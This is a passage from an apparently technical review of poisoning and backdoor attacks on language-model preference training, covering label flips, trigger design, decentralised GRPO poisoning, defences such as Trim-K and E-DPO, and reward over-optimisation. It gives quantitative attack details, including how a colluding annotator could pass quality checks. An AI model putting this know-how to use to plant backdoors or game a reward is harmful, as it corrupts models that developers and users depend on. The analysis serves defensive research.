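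More importantly, Nika and colleagues assume that their RLHF learner always finds the best policy for the reward it has learned. This assumption removes the sampling barrier, so their theorem doesn't contradict Sanderson and colleagues' results. The theorem compares how much data an attacker needs when optimisation is perfect. It covers only attacks that add pairs, and Nika and colleagues leave label flips to future work.

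### How much depends on the model, the trigger and the loss?

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *POISONBENCH*, tested 22 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, mostly using DPO. They kept the SFT data clean and ran two kinds of backdoor attack. One rewrote the chosen answers in 3% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons so that they mentioned Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The other flipped 5% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and aimed to damage one of the four qualities that the dataset scores separately, which are helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following.

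The first attack's effect varied widely between models. Averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the share of answers that mentioned the target by 0.7 percentage points in Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14b. Bigger models were more vulnerable in some families, such as Qwen-2.5, and less vulnerable in others, such as Yi-1.5. The second attack worked more consistently, lowering helpfulness in every model by 21 to 58 points on the reward model's scale, but it affected honesty much less.

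A low score in this benchmark doesn't show that a model is safe, because the same model's score can vary widely with the trigger. Llama-3-8b mentioned Tesla only 5.6 points more often when the trigger was an ordinary question that fitted naturally at the end of a prompt, but 96.6 points more often when it was an out-of-place word. An unusual trigger is easier for the model to distinguish, because a natural one resembles text that also appears in unpoisoned prompts.

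Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% of the same Anthropic data and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose linearly with the poisoning rate. For Llama-3-8b and Tesla, their equation predicts mentions in about 0.25% of answers at a 1% poisoning rate, 4.5% at 3% and 78% at 5%. The effect grows very quickly but is tiny at low rates, which suggests something milder than their conclusion that even a small amount of poison can change a model's behaviour dramatically. The fit was looser for some targets than for others.

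In another test, the trigger was a line giving the current year. The poisoned pairs used two years, and the clean pairs used the two years before them. The backdoor also worked for later years absent from training, and stayed inactive for earlier ones. Helpfulness in Llama-3-8b was about 63 for the earlier years and between 27 and 32 for the rest. The model had learned a rule about dates instead of memorising two strings, so a defence that searched only for the exact trigger text would miss some prompts that activate the backdoor.

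Fu and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b with five preference losses, none of them PPO, on flipped pairs from Anthropic's data. The table shows the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness results.

| Loss | Drop in quality with trigger | Change in quality without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| rDPO, designed for noisy labels | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
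| IPO, designed to reduce overfitting | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO did best with the trigger present, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to overfitting. It also changed most on ordinary prompts, where its helpfulness score differed from a clean model's by 21 points. That might help a developer notice the attack, but it makes IPO a questionable defence. The other four losses are within 2.4 points of each other. Fu and colleagues describe rDPO as more vulnerable, but in their results it is slightly less vulnerable than DPO on average. Although rDPO was designed for noisy labels, it gave almost no protection against poison.

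### Why correcting for random errors doesn't stop an attack

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced rDPO for datasets in which each label has some chance of being wrong. The rDPO loss cancels the effect of these errors on average. In tests on film-review sentiment and Anthropic's comparisons, rDPO handled noisy labels better than ordinary DPO.

The usual way to build a loss with this property assumes that every label is flipped with the same probability ε. Let ℓ be the loss on a pair as labelled and $\bar\ell$ the loss with the labels swapped. The corrected loss is

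$$\ell_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell - \varepsilon\,\bar\ell}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If labels really are flipped at random with probability ε, the average of this expression equals the loss on the true labels. For DPO, $\bar\ell - \ell$ is simply $\Delta_\theta$, so the formula reduces to

$$\ell_{\text{corr}} = \ell - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta_\theta$$

The extra term pushes the model harder towards whichever answer the dataset marks as chosen. This compensates for random label errors, but the attacker sets every label on triggered prompts, so there it strengthens the push towards the harmful answer. With ε at 0.1, the push at the start of training is a quarter stronger than in ordinary DPO, and the added part doesn't fade as the model learns.

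*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that ordinary DPO copes well with pointwise noise, which affects individual answers, but badly with pairwise noise, in which the labels of a pair are swapped. Its method, Dr. DPO, adds a setting that controls how much weight each pair receives during training. Dr. DPO targets labeling mistakes, and its success with those doesn't show that it would resist an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

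### What one flipped label can do

A defence against deliberate flips could start by limiting how much influence any pair can have. Chenye Yang, Weiyu Xu and Lifeng Lai worked out this influence for log-linear DPO in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. As in a reward model, flipping a pair with gap Δ changes the gradient of its loss from −σ(−Δ)∇Δ to σ(Δ)∇Δ. The difference is

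$$\sigma(\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta + \sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla\Delta = \nabla\Delta$$

because σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) add up to one. In a log-linear policy, ∇Δ is a constant:

$$\nabla\Delta = \beta v, \qquad v = \psi(x,y_c) - \psi(x,y_r)$$

Flipping a label therefore shifts the pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, at every point in training. The shifts from several flips add up. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern for reward models that are linear in their features, so the weakness isn't unique to DPO.

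To make training end at a target policy, the attacker must flip preference labels so that the resulting shifts in the gradient cancel $g^\dagger$, the clean loss's gradient at that policy. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector has a norm above 1, so each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$. Reaching the target exactly therefore takes at least $\|g^\dagger\|/(2\beta)$ flips.

It usually takes more, because the shifts rarely all point the same way. Let B be the length of the largest shift and μ the greatest similarity in direction between any two of them, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No set of K flips can succeed exactly if

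$$\|g^\dagger\|^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

If each flipped label causes a shift of at most B, 100 flips could add up to a shift of 100B when the shifts are parallel, but only 10B when they are perpendicular. Varied preference data is therefore harder to exploit, at least for an attacker who can only flip existing labels. A trigger may help the attacker because it gives many unrelated pairs a shared feature.

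Finding the smallest successful set of flips is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on small subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which is built from Reddit votes. In one test they planted 7 flips among 50 pairs, and both methods recovered all 7. Retraining on the flipped data gave a policy far closer to the attacker's target than to the clean policy. But the researchers had constructed each target so that a solution existed, and the 7 flips were 14% of the data. The test shows that an attacker can find a small set of flips when one exists, but it does not measure how often one exists.

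### Removing the pairs with the most influence

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, base a defence on this result. Before training, a developer can calculate $s_i = \beta\|v_i\|$, the most that flipping pair $i$'s label could change its gradient. Flipping a label changes the direction of $v_i$ but not its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels can't alter $s_i$.

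Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It makes no attempt to work out which labels are false. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but gives the top K less weight. If the pair ranked r has the r-th highest score, its weight is

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{K+1-r}{\tau}\right) \quad\text{for } r \le K, \qquad w = 1 \quad\text{otherwise}$$

The temperature τ controls how much the method reduces the pairs' weights. A value near zero effectively removes the pairs, and a very large value effectively gives ordinary DPO. In the main experiments, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the highest-scoring pair kept about 9% of its weight.

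Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far Trim-K's gradient can be from the one that ordinary DPO would have on clean data. If the dataset has N pairs, the attacker flips at most K of them, and δ is the highest score left after trimming, the distance is at most

$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N} \;+\; \frac{K\delta}{N-K}$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the j-th highest score. The first term covers the information lost with the removed pairs and the second covers flips among the pairs that remain. Dividing the limit by a measure of how sharply the loss curves turns it into a limit on how far the trained weights can move.

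Under this guarantee, the limit for Trim-K is never lower than the limit for ordinary DPO with no defence. The shifts from individual flips add up, so K flips can move ordinary DPO's gradient by at most the sum of the K highest scores divided by N, which is already part of the first term in Trim-K's limit. Yang and colleagues also prove a tighter version that uses the actual loss of information, which may be much smaller if the removed pairs resemble the others. Under that version, whether trimming helps depends on the dataset, and they say their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

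Their main tests used 160,000 training pairs from SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped. They describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of what attackers do. The policy was a log-linear model with 384 features from a small text-embedding network. They measured the KL divergence between each trained policy and the one DPO learned from clean data, so lower is better.

When the attack flipped the highest-scoring pairs, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This case favours the defence most, because the attack concentrated on the pairs that Trim-K removes. Against a search method from the same researchers' earlier work, which picks flips to reach a particular target, the defence worked best with an added penalty for moving away from the reference weights. That penalty alone gave a divergence of 0.130. Adding Soft-Trim-K lowered it to 0.123,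 and adding Trim-K instead lowered it to 0.118, a reduction of about 9%.

Trimming also does some harm when there is little or no attack. On SHP, Anthropic's comparisons and UltraFeedback, the penalised versions of both methods beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped. At lower rates, the loss of clean data and the penalty could do more damage than the attack did. The developer must also guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards or discounts more good data than necessary.

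Most of the backdoors in this literature poison 5% of the data or less, and many put the trigger in randomly chosen pairs. If an attacker poisoned a random 5% of pairs and the trigger left their scores unchanged, removing the top 5% with Trim-K would catch only about one in twenty of the poisoned pairs. In a full language model, the features also change during training, so a score calculated at the start could soon be out of date. Yang and colleagues have tried small nonlinear policies, but they regard those results as preliminary.

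### Training without preference labels

GRPO with rule-based rewards has no preference labels for an attacker to flip. But it only works for tasks where a rule can check whether an answer is good, such as arithmetic, and not for questions like the one about a partner's text messages.

Removing the labels also leaves other ways to poison training, which Sanderson and colleagues set aside by assuming that one trusted organisation runs all of it. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies decentralised GRPO, in which computers with different owners generate answers and share them. Each computer then calculates the rewards and updates its own copy of the model. This requires little communication because the computers exchange only text, but each copy is trained on answers from strangers' computers.

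The attacker in this study could only share malicious answers. Within 20 rounds of training, more than 60%, and at times 100%, of the answers from honest participants' models contained the attacker's content. The attack worked both when each participant chose its own prompts and when everyone answered the same ones.

GRPO's way of assigning credit helps to explain how this can happen. For a group of answers to one prompt with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer i is

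$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and in the standard version it applies to every token of the answer. Suppose the attacker submits a correct solution with a line of propaganda in the middle, and three honest answers are wrong. A rule that checks only the result gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The attacker's answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6, so training reinforces the propaganda along with the arithmetic.

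Shared answers also bypass the sampling barrier. An honest participant's model trains on an answer containing propaganda it might never have written itself, much as DPO trains on whatever the dataset supplies. *Hail to the Thief* proposes two defences and reports that they stopped all the attacks aimed at a particular subject area.

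## What does the KL penalty protect against, and what does it hold back?

The sampling barrier limits how quickly PPO can find a poisoned answer, while the KL penalty limits how strongly the RLHF objective favours that answer under both PPO and DPO. But the penalty applies to any departure from the reference model, whether it makes the policy more or less harmful, so its effect on safety depends on how safe the reference model already is.

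### One harmful answer and one refusal

Consider a prompt with only two possible answers, one harmful and one a refusal. Let p be the reference model's probability of giving the harmful answer, q the best policy's probability of giving it, and m the amount by which its reward exceeds the refusal's. Writing out the exact solution of the RLHF objective for both answers and dividing one by the other removes Z(x) and leaves

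$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{m/\beta}$$

Under the best policy, the odds of the harmful answer over the refusal are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(m/β), where m is the harmful answer's reward minus the refusal's and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The table shows two cases. In the first, the reference model gives the harmful answer 1% of the time, and a poisoned reward model scores it 2 points above the refusal. In the second, the reference model gives the harmful answer half the time, and an accurate reward model scores it 2 points below the refusal.

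| β | Harmful answers after poisoned rewards (1% at the start) | Harmful answers after accurate rewards (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 36% | 2% |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |

A large β limits the damage from poisoning, but it also keeps an unsafe model from becoming as safe as accurate rewards could make it. The same figures hold when there are many harmful answers and many refusals, as long as all answers of the same kind get the same score.

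A safer reference model gives limited protection against poison. The harmful answer becomes the more likely one when β falls below m/log((1 − p)/p), which is 0.43 in the poisoned case. If the reference model gave the harmful answer only once in a million tries, the threshold would still be 0.14, and at β = 0.1 the best policy would give that answer more than 99% of the time. In practice, PPO would probably never sample an answer that rare, so the model wouldn't learn to give it, even though the penalty is too weak to prevent it.

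The penalty is weak here because it grows only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity. If the reference model gives an answer with probability p, a policy that always gives that answer has a KL divergence of log(1/p), which is 4.6 for a 1% answer and 13.8 for a one-in-a-million answer. At β = 0.1, the penalties are 0.46 and 1.4 points of reward, both less than the 2 points the poison adds.

The penalty for removing a common answer is even smaller. If a policy never gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.7, and the penalty is 0.07 points. This asymmetry exists because the usual penalty, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's own answers. Lambert also describes forward KL, which averages over the reference model's answers. Forward KL grows without limit as the policy stops giving an answer that the reference model often gives,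 so using it as the penalty would make an unsafe habit harder to train away.

How much protection a given β provides depends on the reward model and the reference model. Only the ratio m/β appears in the formula, so a β of 0.1 may be strong with one reward model and weak with another whose scores are more spread out. Lambert notes that developers sometimes use an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning as the reference model instead of the SFT model. Two rounds at β = 1, with the reference model replaced by the new policy in between, would raise the probability of the harmful answer from 1% to 7% and then to 36%, the same as one round at β = 0.5.

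Developers also monitor the KL divergence during training, and a very large value can reveal a bug. This monitoring is less likely to reveal a backdoor. If 5% of the training prompts contain a trigger and the policy's compliance rate on those prompts rises from 1% to 100%, the average divergence rises by only 0.23 nats.

### Does a larger β reduce the effect of poisoned labels?

Pathmanathan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO at several values of β, using data with 4% to 5% of the pairs poisoned. They found that the backdoor became more effective as β fell, as measured by both GPT-4's harm ratings and the clean reward model's scores. They attribute this to a small β letting the model move further from its starting point.

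Their explanation fits the weight σ(−Δ) in DPO's gradient, where Δ is proportional to β. Suppose training has raised the log-odds of a harmful chosen answer by 10. At β = 0.5, Δ is 5 and the weight has fallen to 0.007, so the example has little further effect on the model. At β = 0.1, Δ is 1 and the weight is still 0.27.

The optimiser probably matters too. DPO's gradient is also multiplied by β, so lowering β makes each plain gradient step smaller. With plain gradient descent, going from 1% to 50% compliance in the previous section's toy DPO policy would take about twice as long at β = 0.1 as at β = 0.5, the opposite of what the experiment found. But Pathmanathan and colleagues used RMSprop, which divides each step by the size of recent gradients and so largely cancels the factor of β. A developer using a different optimiser might see a weaker trend.

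The experiment is good evidence that β affects how well DPO resists poisoned preferences, at least for one model and one attack. It measured harm on triggered prompts, but not how much useful learning a larger β would also prevent, and it didn't test PPO.

The advice reverses when the SFT data is poisoned. The SFT model usually serves as the reference model, so a large β would preserve its backdoor. Suppose the trigger makes that model comply with a harmful request 90% of the time, and an accurate reward model scores refusal 2 points higher than compliance. The best policy would still comply 55% of the time at β = 1, but only 14% of the time at β = 0.5.

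### What does the differential privacy proof imply about poison?

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF*, prove that the KL penalty limits how much any one preference label can affect the model's answers, which seems to be a more general guarantee. Differential privacy requires randomness, which here comes from sampling an answer, with no added noise.

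An algorithm has ε-label differential privacy if, for any two datasets $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one label, and any set of answers S,

$$\Pr[\text{answer}\in S \mid D_1] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{answer}\in S \mid D_2]$$

A small ε means that changing one label barely changes the probability of any answer. The proof starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If changing one label moves every answer's reward by at most δ, it changes exp(r/β) by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). It changes the normalising sum Z(x) by no more than the same factor, so together

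$$\varepsilon = \frac{2\delta}{\beta}$$

This holds for any reference model. A larger β gives a smaller ε, which agrees with the direction of Pathmanathan and colleagues' result.

The remaining step is to limit δ. Zhang and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that the weights have length at most B, and that the n preference pairs cover every direction in the space of features. They obtain

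$$\varepsilon = \frac{(2+2e^{2B})\,\kappa\,d}{n\beta}$$

where κ is larger when the coverage is less even. Each label has less influence as the dataset grows.

The privacy guarantee limits the effect of changing one person's data, but an attacker may change many labels. If one changed label can multiply the probability of an answer by at most exp(ε), K changed labels can multiply it by at most exp(Kε). For a dataset the size of harmless-base, with β at 0.1, B and κ at 1, and only ten features, ε is about 0.04. Ten flipped labels could then raise a 1% chance of a harmful answer to at most about 1.5%, which is a useful guarantee. For the 212 flips that damaged Rando and Tramèr's reward model, the permitted factor is about 4,300, so the limit on the probability is far above 1 and provides no guarantee.

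A real reward model has many more than ten features. With 4,096, a plausible size for the last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, ε is about 16, so the theorem guarantees only that a single flipped label can't multiply a probability by more than about ten million. The actual effect may be smaller.

Triggers cause a more basic problem because the theorem requires good coverage in every direction. In the toy reward model described earlier, only triggered pairs provide information about the weights that the trigger activates. If an attacker flips the labels on all K of those pairs, the limit on their combined influence doesn't depend on K, because halving K doubles the limit for each label. With B at 1 and β at 0.1, the permitted factor is at least exp(42), however few pairs the attacker uses. The theorem therefore gives no protection against a backdoor whose trigger appears only in poisoned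 data.

The guarantee also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum. If the trained policy's log-probability for some answer can be off by up to *a*, then ε grows by 2*a*, and *a* could be large for long answers. Zhang and colleagues also note that their privacy guarantee covers a single sampled answer and weakens to *T*ε for anyone who sees *T* answers. This matters less for poisoning, because the limit on each answer's probability stays the same.

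### Does the penalty keep harmful answers alive?

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, criticise the KL penalty for preserving too much of the reference model. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as reading a partner's text messages, and a query, which is the wording around it. A jailbreak keeps the concept but changes the query, for example by placing the request in a story. They argue that pre-training teaches the model many harmful answers about such concepts, that SFT doesn't remove them, and that the KL penalty then carries them into the final model.

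They also prove that jailbreaks are unavoidable under certain assumptions, including that safety training leaves harmful answers possible and that the attacker can shift the model's distribution over answers by a given amount. Their lower bound on the attacker's chance of success rises when harmful answers outnumber safe ones. But it can fall to zero or below if training has concentrated the model's probability on very safe answers, so the theorem doesn't rule out a model that resists this attacker.

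The claim about the penalty is strictly true but proves little. The exact solution does give a positive probability to every answer that has one under the reference model, but an ordinary language model gives every string of words a positive probability with or without the penalty. Su and colleagues acknowledge that training can push the probability of a harmful answer close to zero, and how close it gets is what matters. According to the formula for two answers, accurate rewards can make a common harmful answer extremely rare when β is small, so the penalty is a serious obstacle only when β is large compared with the reward model's margins.

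The formula also treats each prompt separately. It gives the best policy for the jailbreak prompt only if the reward model judges answers to that prompt correctly, and PPO can approach that policy only if training covers such prompts or generalises to them. If training does neither, the policy may keep behaving like the reference model on those prompts, whatever the value of β.

Su and colleagues propose changing the reference model's prompt instead of weakening the penalty. Their method, E-RLHF, puts a short instruction to follow ethical standards in front of each harmful training prompt, but only when calculating the reference model's probabilities. The policy still sees the original prompt, x. If $x_s$ is the prompt with the instruction, the best policy becomes

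$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the same as keeping the ordinary penalty and adding a bonus of

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x_s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

to the reward. The bonus is positive for answers that the safety instruction makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. If the instruction lowered the reference model's harmful answers from 50% to 10%, accurate rewards with a margin of 2 and β = 1 would leave the policy giving them 1.5% of the time, compared with 12% under ordinary RLHF.

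Su and colleagues tested the idea with a version of DPO called E-DPO, not with PPO. They started from a public SFT model and a public preference dataset, and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to identify which prompts were harmful. They then tested plain harmful requests and ten kinds of attack on HarmBench and the first 100 prompts of AdvBench. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the plain requests and the attacks.

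| Training | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 44.5% | 40.1% |
| DPO | 42.0% | 28.4% |
| E-DPO, best of four instructions | 37.0% | 20.9% |
| E-DPO, weakest of four instructions | 41.9% | 29.0% |
| E-DPO, best instruction added to every prompt | 43.3% | 31.5% |
| DPO with LoRA | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| E-DPO with LoRA | 39.0% | 23.7% |

With the best of four instruction wordings, E-DPO lowered the success rate of every attack on HarmBench compared with DPO. The gain depended heavily on the wording and nearly disappeared on HarmBench with the weakest one. On AdvBench, the weakest wording did slightly worse than DPO, which contradicts the claim that the method never fails. Su and colleagues reported results for all four wordings on the same benchmarks, so the best one's lead may be partly luck.

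Adding the instruction to every prompt, including harmless ones, removed the benefit. Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the reference model should change only on harmful prompts. But a different instruction, which asked for safe and helpful answers, lowered the HarmBench rate slightly when added to every prompt, from 42.0% to 40.7%.

None of these models was safe by the standards of a commercial chatbot. Even the best version complied with 23.5% of HarmBench's requests without a jailbreak. It scored 6.6 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, compared with 6.3 for the SFT model and 6.8 for the DPO model, so making it safer may have left it slightly less helpful than the DPO model.

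A simpler measure, starting each conversation with a standard safety message, worked about as well as E-DPO. It lowered the ordinary DPO model's HarmBench rate from 42.0% to 35.8%, slightly below E-DPO's rate without the message. Combining the two lowered the rate to 30.7%. It makes sense that the message and E-DPO have similar effects, because E-RLHF partly trains the model to behave as if the safety instruction were always there.

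These experiments show that a safer reference model can reduce jailbreaks a little. Su and colleagues didn't vary β or remove the KL penalty, so the experiments don't establish that the penalty causes jailbreaks.

E-DPO might also offer some protection against flipped labels, although nobody has tested this. On a harmful prompt, the safety instruction makes the reference model more likely to refuse and less likely to give the harmful answer, so the untrained policy already seems to favour the harmful answer by comparison. A flipped pair therefore starts with a positive Δ and a weight below one half, while a correct pair starts with a weight above one half. In the example where the instruction lowers harmful answers from 50% to 10%, the weights at β = 0.1 would be 0.45 and 0.55, too small a difference to stop a trigger.

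### When the reward is wrong by accident

Developers adopted the KL penalty mainly to limit over-optimisation. According to Lambert, over-optimised models may repeat themselves, switch languages or fill their answers with special characters. He describes a test in which Anthropic split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, then used one reward model to train the language model and the other as a check. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the training reward model no longer carried over to the other. A check like this can detect accidental errors that differ between the halves, but would miss a backdoor present in both.

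In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when a KL penalty is enough to prevent this. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which true performance began to fall once the policy had moved too far from its starting point. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the reward model's error. Whether the penalty works depends on how often the reference model's answers have extremely large errors.

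A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Writing $\bar F(x)$ for the probability of a value above x, the condition is

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{sx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad\text{for every } s>0$$

Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward.

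To see why this costs so little, suppose a policy raises its average reward by about 10 by giving answers that score around t a fraction 10/t of the time. If the reference model produces such answers with probability b, which is much smaller, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\frac{10}{t}\left(\log\frac{10/t}{b} - 1\right)$$

The table compares a heavy-tailed reward, for which b = 1/t², with a light-tailed one, for which b = exp(−t).

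| Score of the rare answers (t) | How often the policy gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can make its exploit rarer and more extreme until the penalty is negligible, whereas the same gain with the light tail always requires a divergence of about 10. If the enormous rewards come from errors, the average true quality stays close to the reference model's despite the optimisation. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

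Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can improve the answers. If error and true quality are independent and both light-tailed, and true quality has no upper limit, then the average true quality of the best policy grows without limit as β, the penalty's weight, approaches zero. They concede that real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that PPO would find one. PPO would have trouble learning from an answer with an enormous reward if the policy sampled it only once in a hundred thousand answers, just as it has trouble learning from a rare poisoned answer. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed β is more likely to raise both the reward and the KL divergence. They think failure is more likely when developers cap the divergence or keep adjusting β to hit a target divergence,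 because the policy can then gain reward only by using its limited divergence more efficiently.

Their measurements suggest that current reward models are fairly safe from this problem. They scored 30,000 random token strings with a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama 7B chat model. Pythia's scores for the random strings and Starling's scores for the Llama texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, but Starling's scores for the random strings were ambiguous.

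They then searched automatically for strings that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary answers, but it was gibberish with a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. Giving that string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02 and produce a KL divergence of 13.35. The penalty is therefore very good at preventing such gibberish. It helps less against odd answers that a language model might plausibly write, like some that Bukharin and colleagues' trained attacker found.

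Poisoning can work without a heavy tail, since a margin of 2 was enough in the two-answer example. It also violates the independence assumption, because a flipped label raises the reward where the true quality is low. Finding that reward models have light tails is therefore not evidence that the KL penalty will restrain a backdoor.

Limiting the size of rewards could help with both problems. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic case. A bound would also limit the attacker's margin. If two scores could differ by at most 1, poisoned rewards at β = 0.5 would raise the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to at most 7%, instead of 36%. But the bound would also weaken accurate rewards for refusing, which is much the same drawback as that of a larger β.

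### Other penalties, or none

Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. Researchers have proposed many other ways to control training, and he observes that these often disappear in the next generation of models. Three of them have plausible consequences for poisoning, although none of the evidence he describes comes from poisoned data:

- InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, mixed ordinary pre-training text into reinforcement learning to keep abilities it would otherwise have lost. This could help preserve a backdoor if the text contained the same poison.
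- Some versions of DPO add a term that directly raises the probability of the chosen answer. In a flipped pair the chosen answer is the harmful one, so the extra term would teach the model to copy it, much as poisoned SFT data does.
- Llama 2's reward model was trained to leave a wider gap between two answers when annotators had expressed a stronger preference. A hostile annotator could exploit this by always claiming the strongest preference.

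Many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. Lambert's examples include Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1. These models train for much longer than models in traditional RLHF, and the penalty would stop them from exploring far enough from the starting model. The penalty is also less necessary because rules that check maths answers are harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model.

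That reasoning doesn't carry over to training on human preferences. As β approaches zero, even a tiny poisoned margin is enough for the harmful answer to dominate the optimal policy, and only the sampling barrier and the length of training can keep the model from reaching that policy. A developer who drops the penalty for maths and then adds a learned reward for safety or helpfulness to the same run would lose the penalty's protection where the reward depends on annotators.

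The policy may stay fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert describes research in which models trained this way with reinforcement learning forgot less of their earlier training than models trained with SFT, because they learned from their own answers. In one navigation task, models were trained on instructions that used compass directions and tested on instructions that used left and right. Reinforcement learning raised test accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%. These studies measured ordinary skills. If the same holds for safety, training without a penalty might preserve a model's refusals, but it might also preserve a backdoor, as GRPO did in Zhan and colleagues' programming agents.

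## How do the collection and checking of preference data affect the risk?

Developers can also keep poisoned data out of the dataset through their choice of who writes the prompts, labels the answers and checks the labels. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* lists many of these decisions and finds that they vary widely between existing pipelines, often with no reason given. Researchers have tested only a few of them for their effect on poisoning.

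### Splitting the work between annotators

In Anthropic's harmless-base dataset, the annotator who wrote each prompt also ranked the answers to it. This helps a backdoor attacker, who needs to put a trigger in the prompt and a false label on the same pair of answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest in a footnote that having different people write the prompts and rank the answers would make the pipeline more robust. They didn't test this, and Anthropic hadn't tried it because using a single annotator gave good results.

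A rough calculation suggests the benefit could be large. Suppose 5% of annotators collude and put a trigger in every prompt they write. If the developer assigns each pair to a random labeller, attackers will label only 5% of the triggered pairs, so flipped pairs make up 0.25% of the dataset instead of 5%. More importantly, honest people label the other 95% of triggered pairs, which provides the evidence against the backdoor that is normally missing. By the balance equation for reward models, the safer answer would still score about 2.9 points higher when the trigger is present.

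This protection disappears if annotators can choose their own tasks, because attackers could then look for each other's prompts. It also wouldn't stop an attack like RankPoison with a common question word as its trigger, since a hostile annotator would often find that word in other people's prompts.

Developers can also ask several people to label each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes a majority vote as the standard way to combine their answers. If 5% of labellers are hostile and the honest ones never make mistakes, the attackers win the vote on about 0.7% of pairs with three labellers and 0.1% with five.

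However, honest labellers make mistakes. Two people who each pick the better answer 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, close to the 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues measured. With three such labellers, the worse answer wins the vote 16% of the time. If an attacker replaces one of them and always votes for the worse answer, that answer wins 44% of the time. An attacker with one of the three votes on every triggered pair therefore couldn't make the reward model score harmful answers above safe ones, but could make the scores almost equal. The poisoning experiments described so far didn't test how often a vote would overrule the attacker, because they flipped each pair's final label directly.

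Close votes also depend on which honest annotators take part. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on harmfulness. The majority label changed on 17 prompts when the simulation drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and on 11 when it drew only from the less consistent half.

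Checking each annotator's work would catch careless people and crude saboteurs, but it could miss a backdoor attacker. Some developers compare annotators' answers with "gold" labels written by the developers themselves. An attacker can pass this test by honestly labelling every pair that doesn't contain the trigger. Relabelling a sample of each person's work isn't much better. Suppose someone labels 2,000 pairs and flips 212 of them. With the error rates above, a second labeller would disagree with this person on about 41.5% of pairs, compared with 37.5% for an honest annotator. If the developer relabelled 100 pairs, the standard error would be about 5 points, so the difference would be too small to notice.

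### New prompts and repeated rounds

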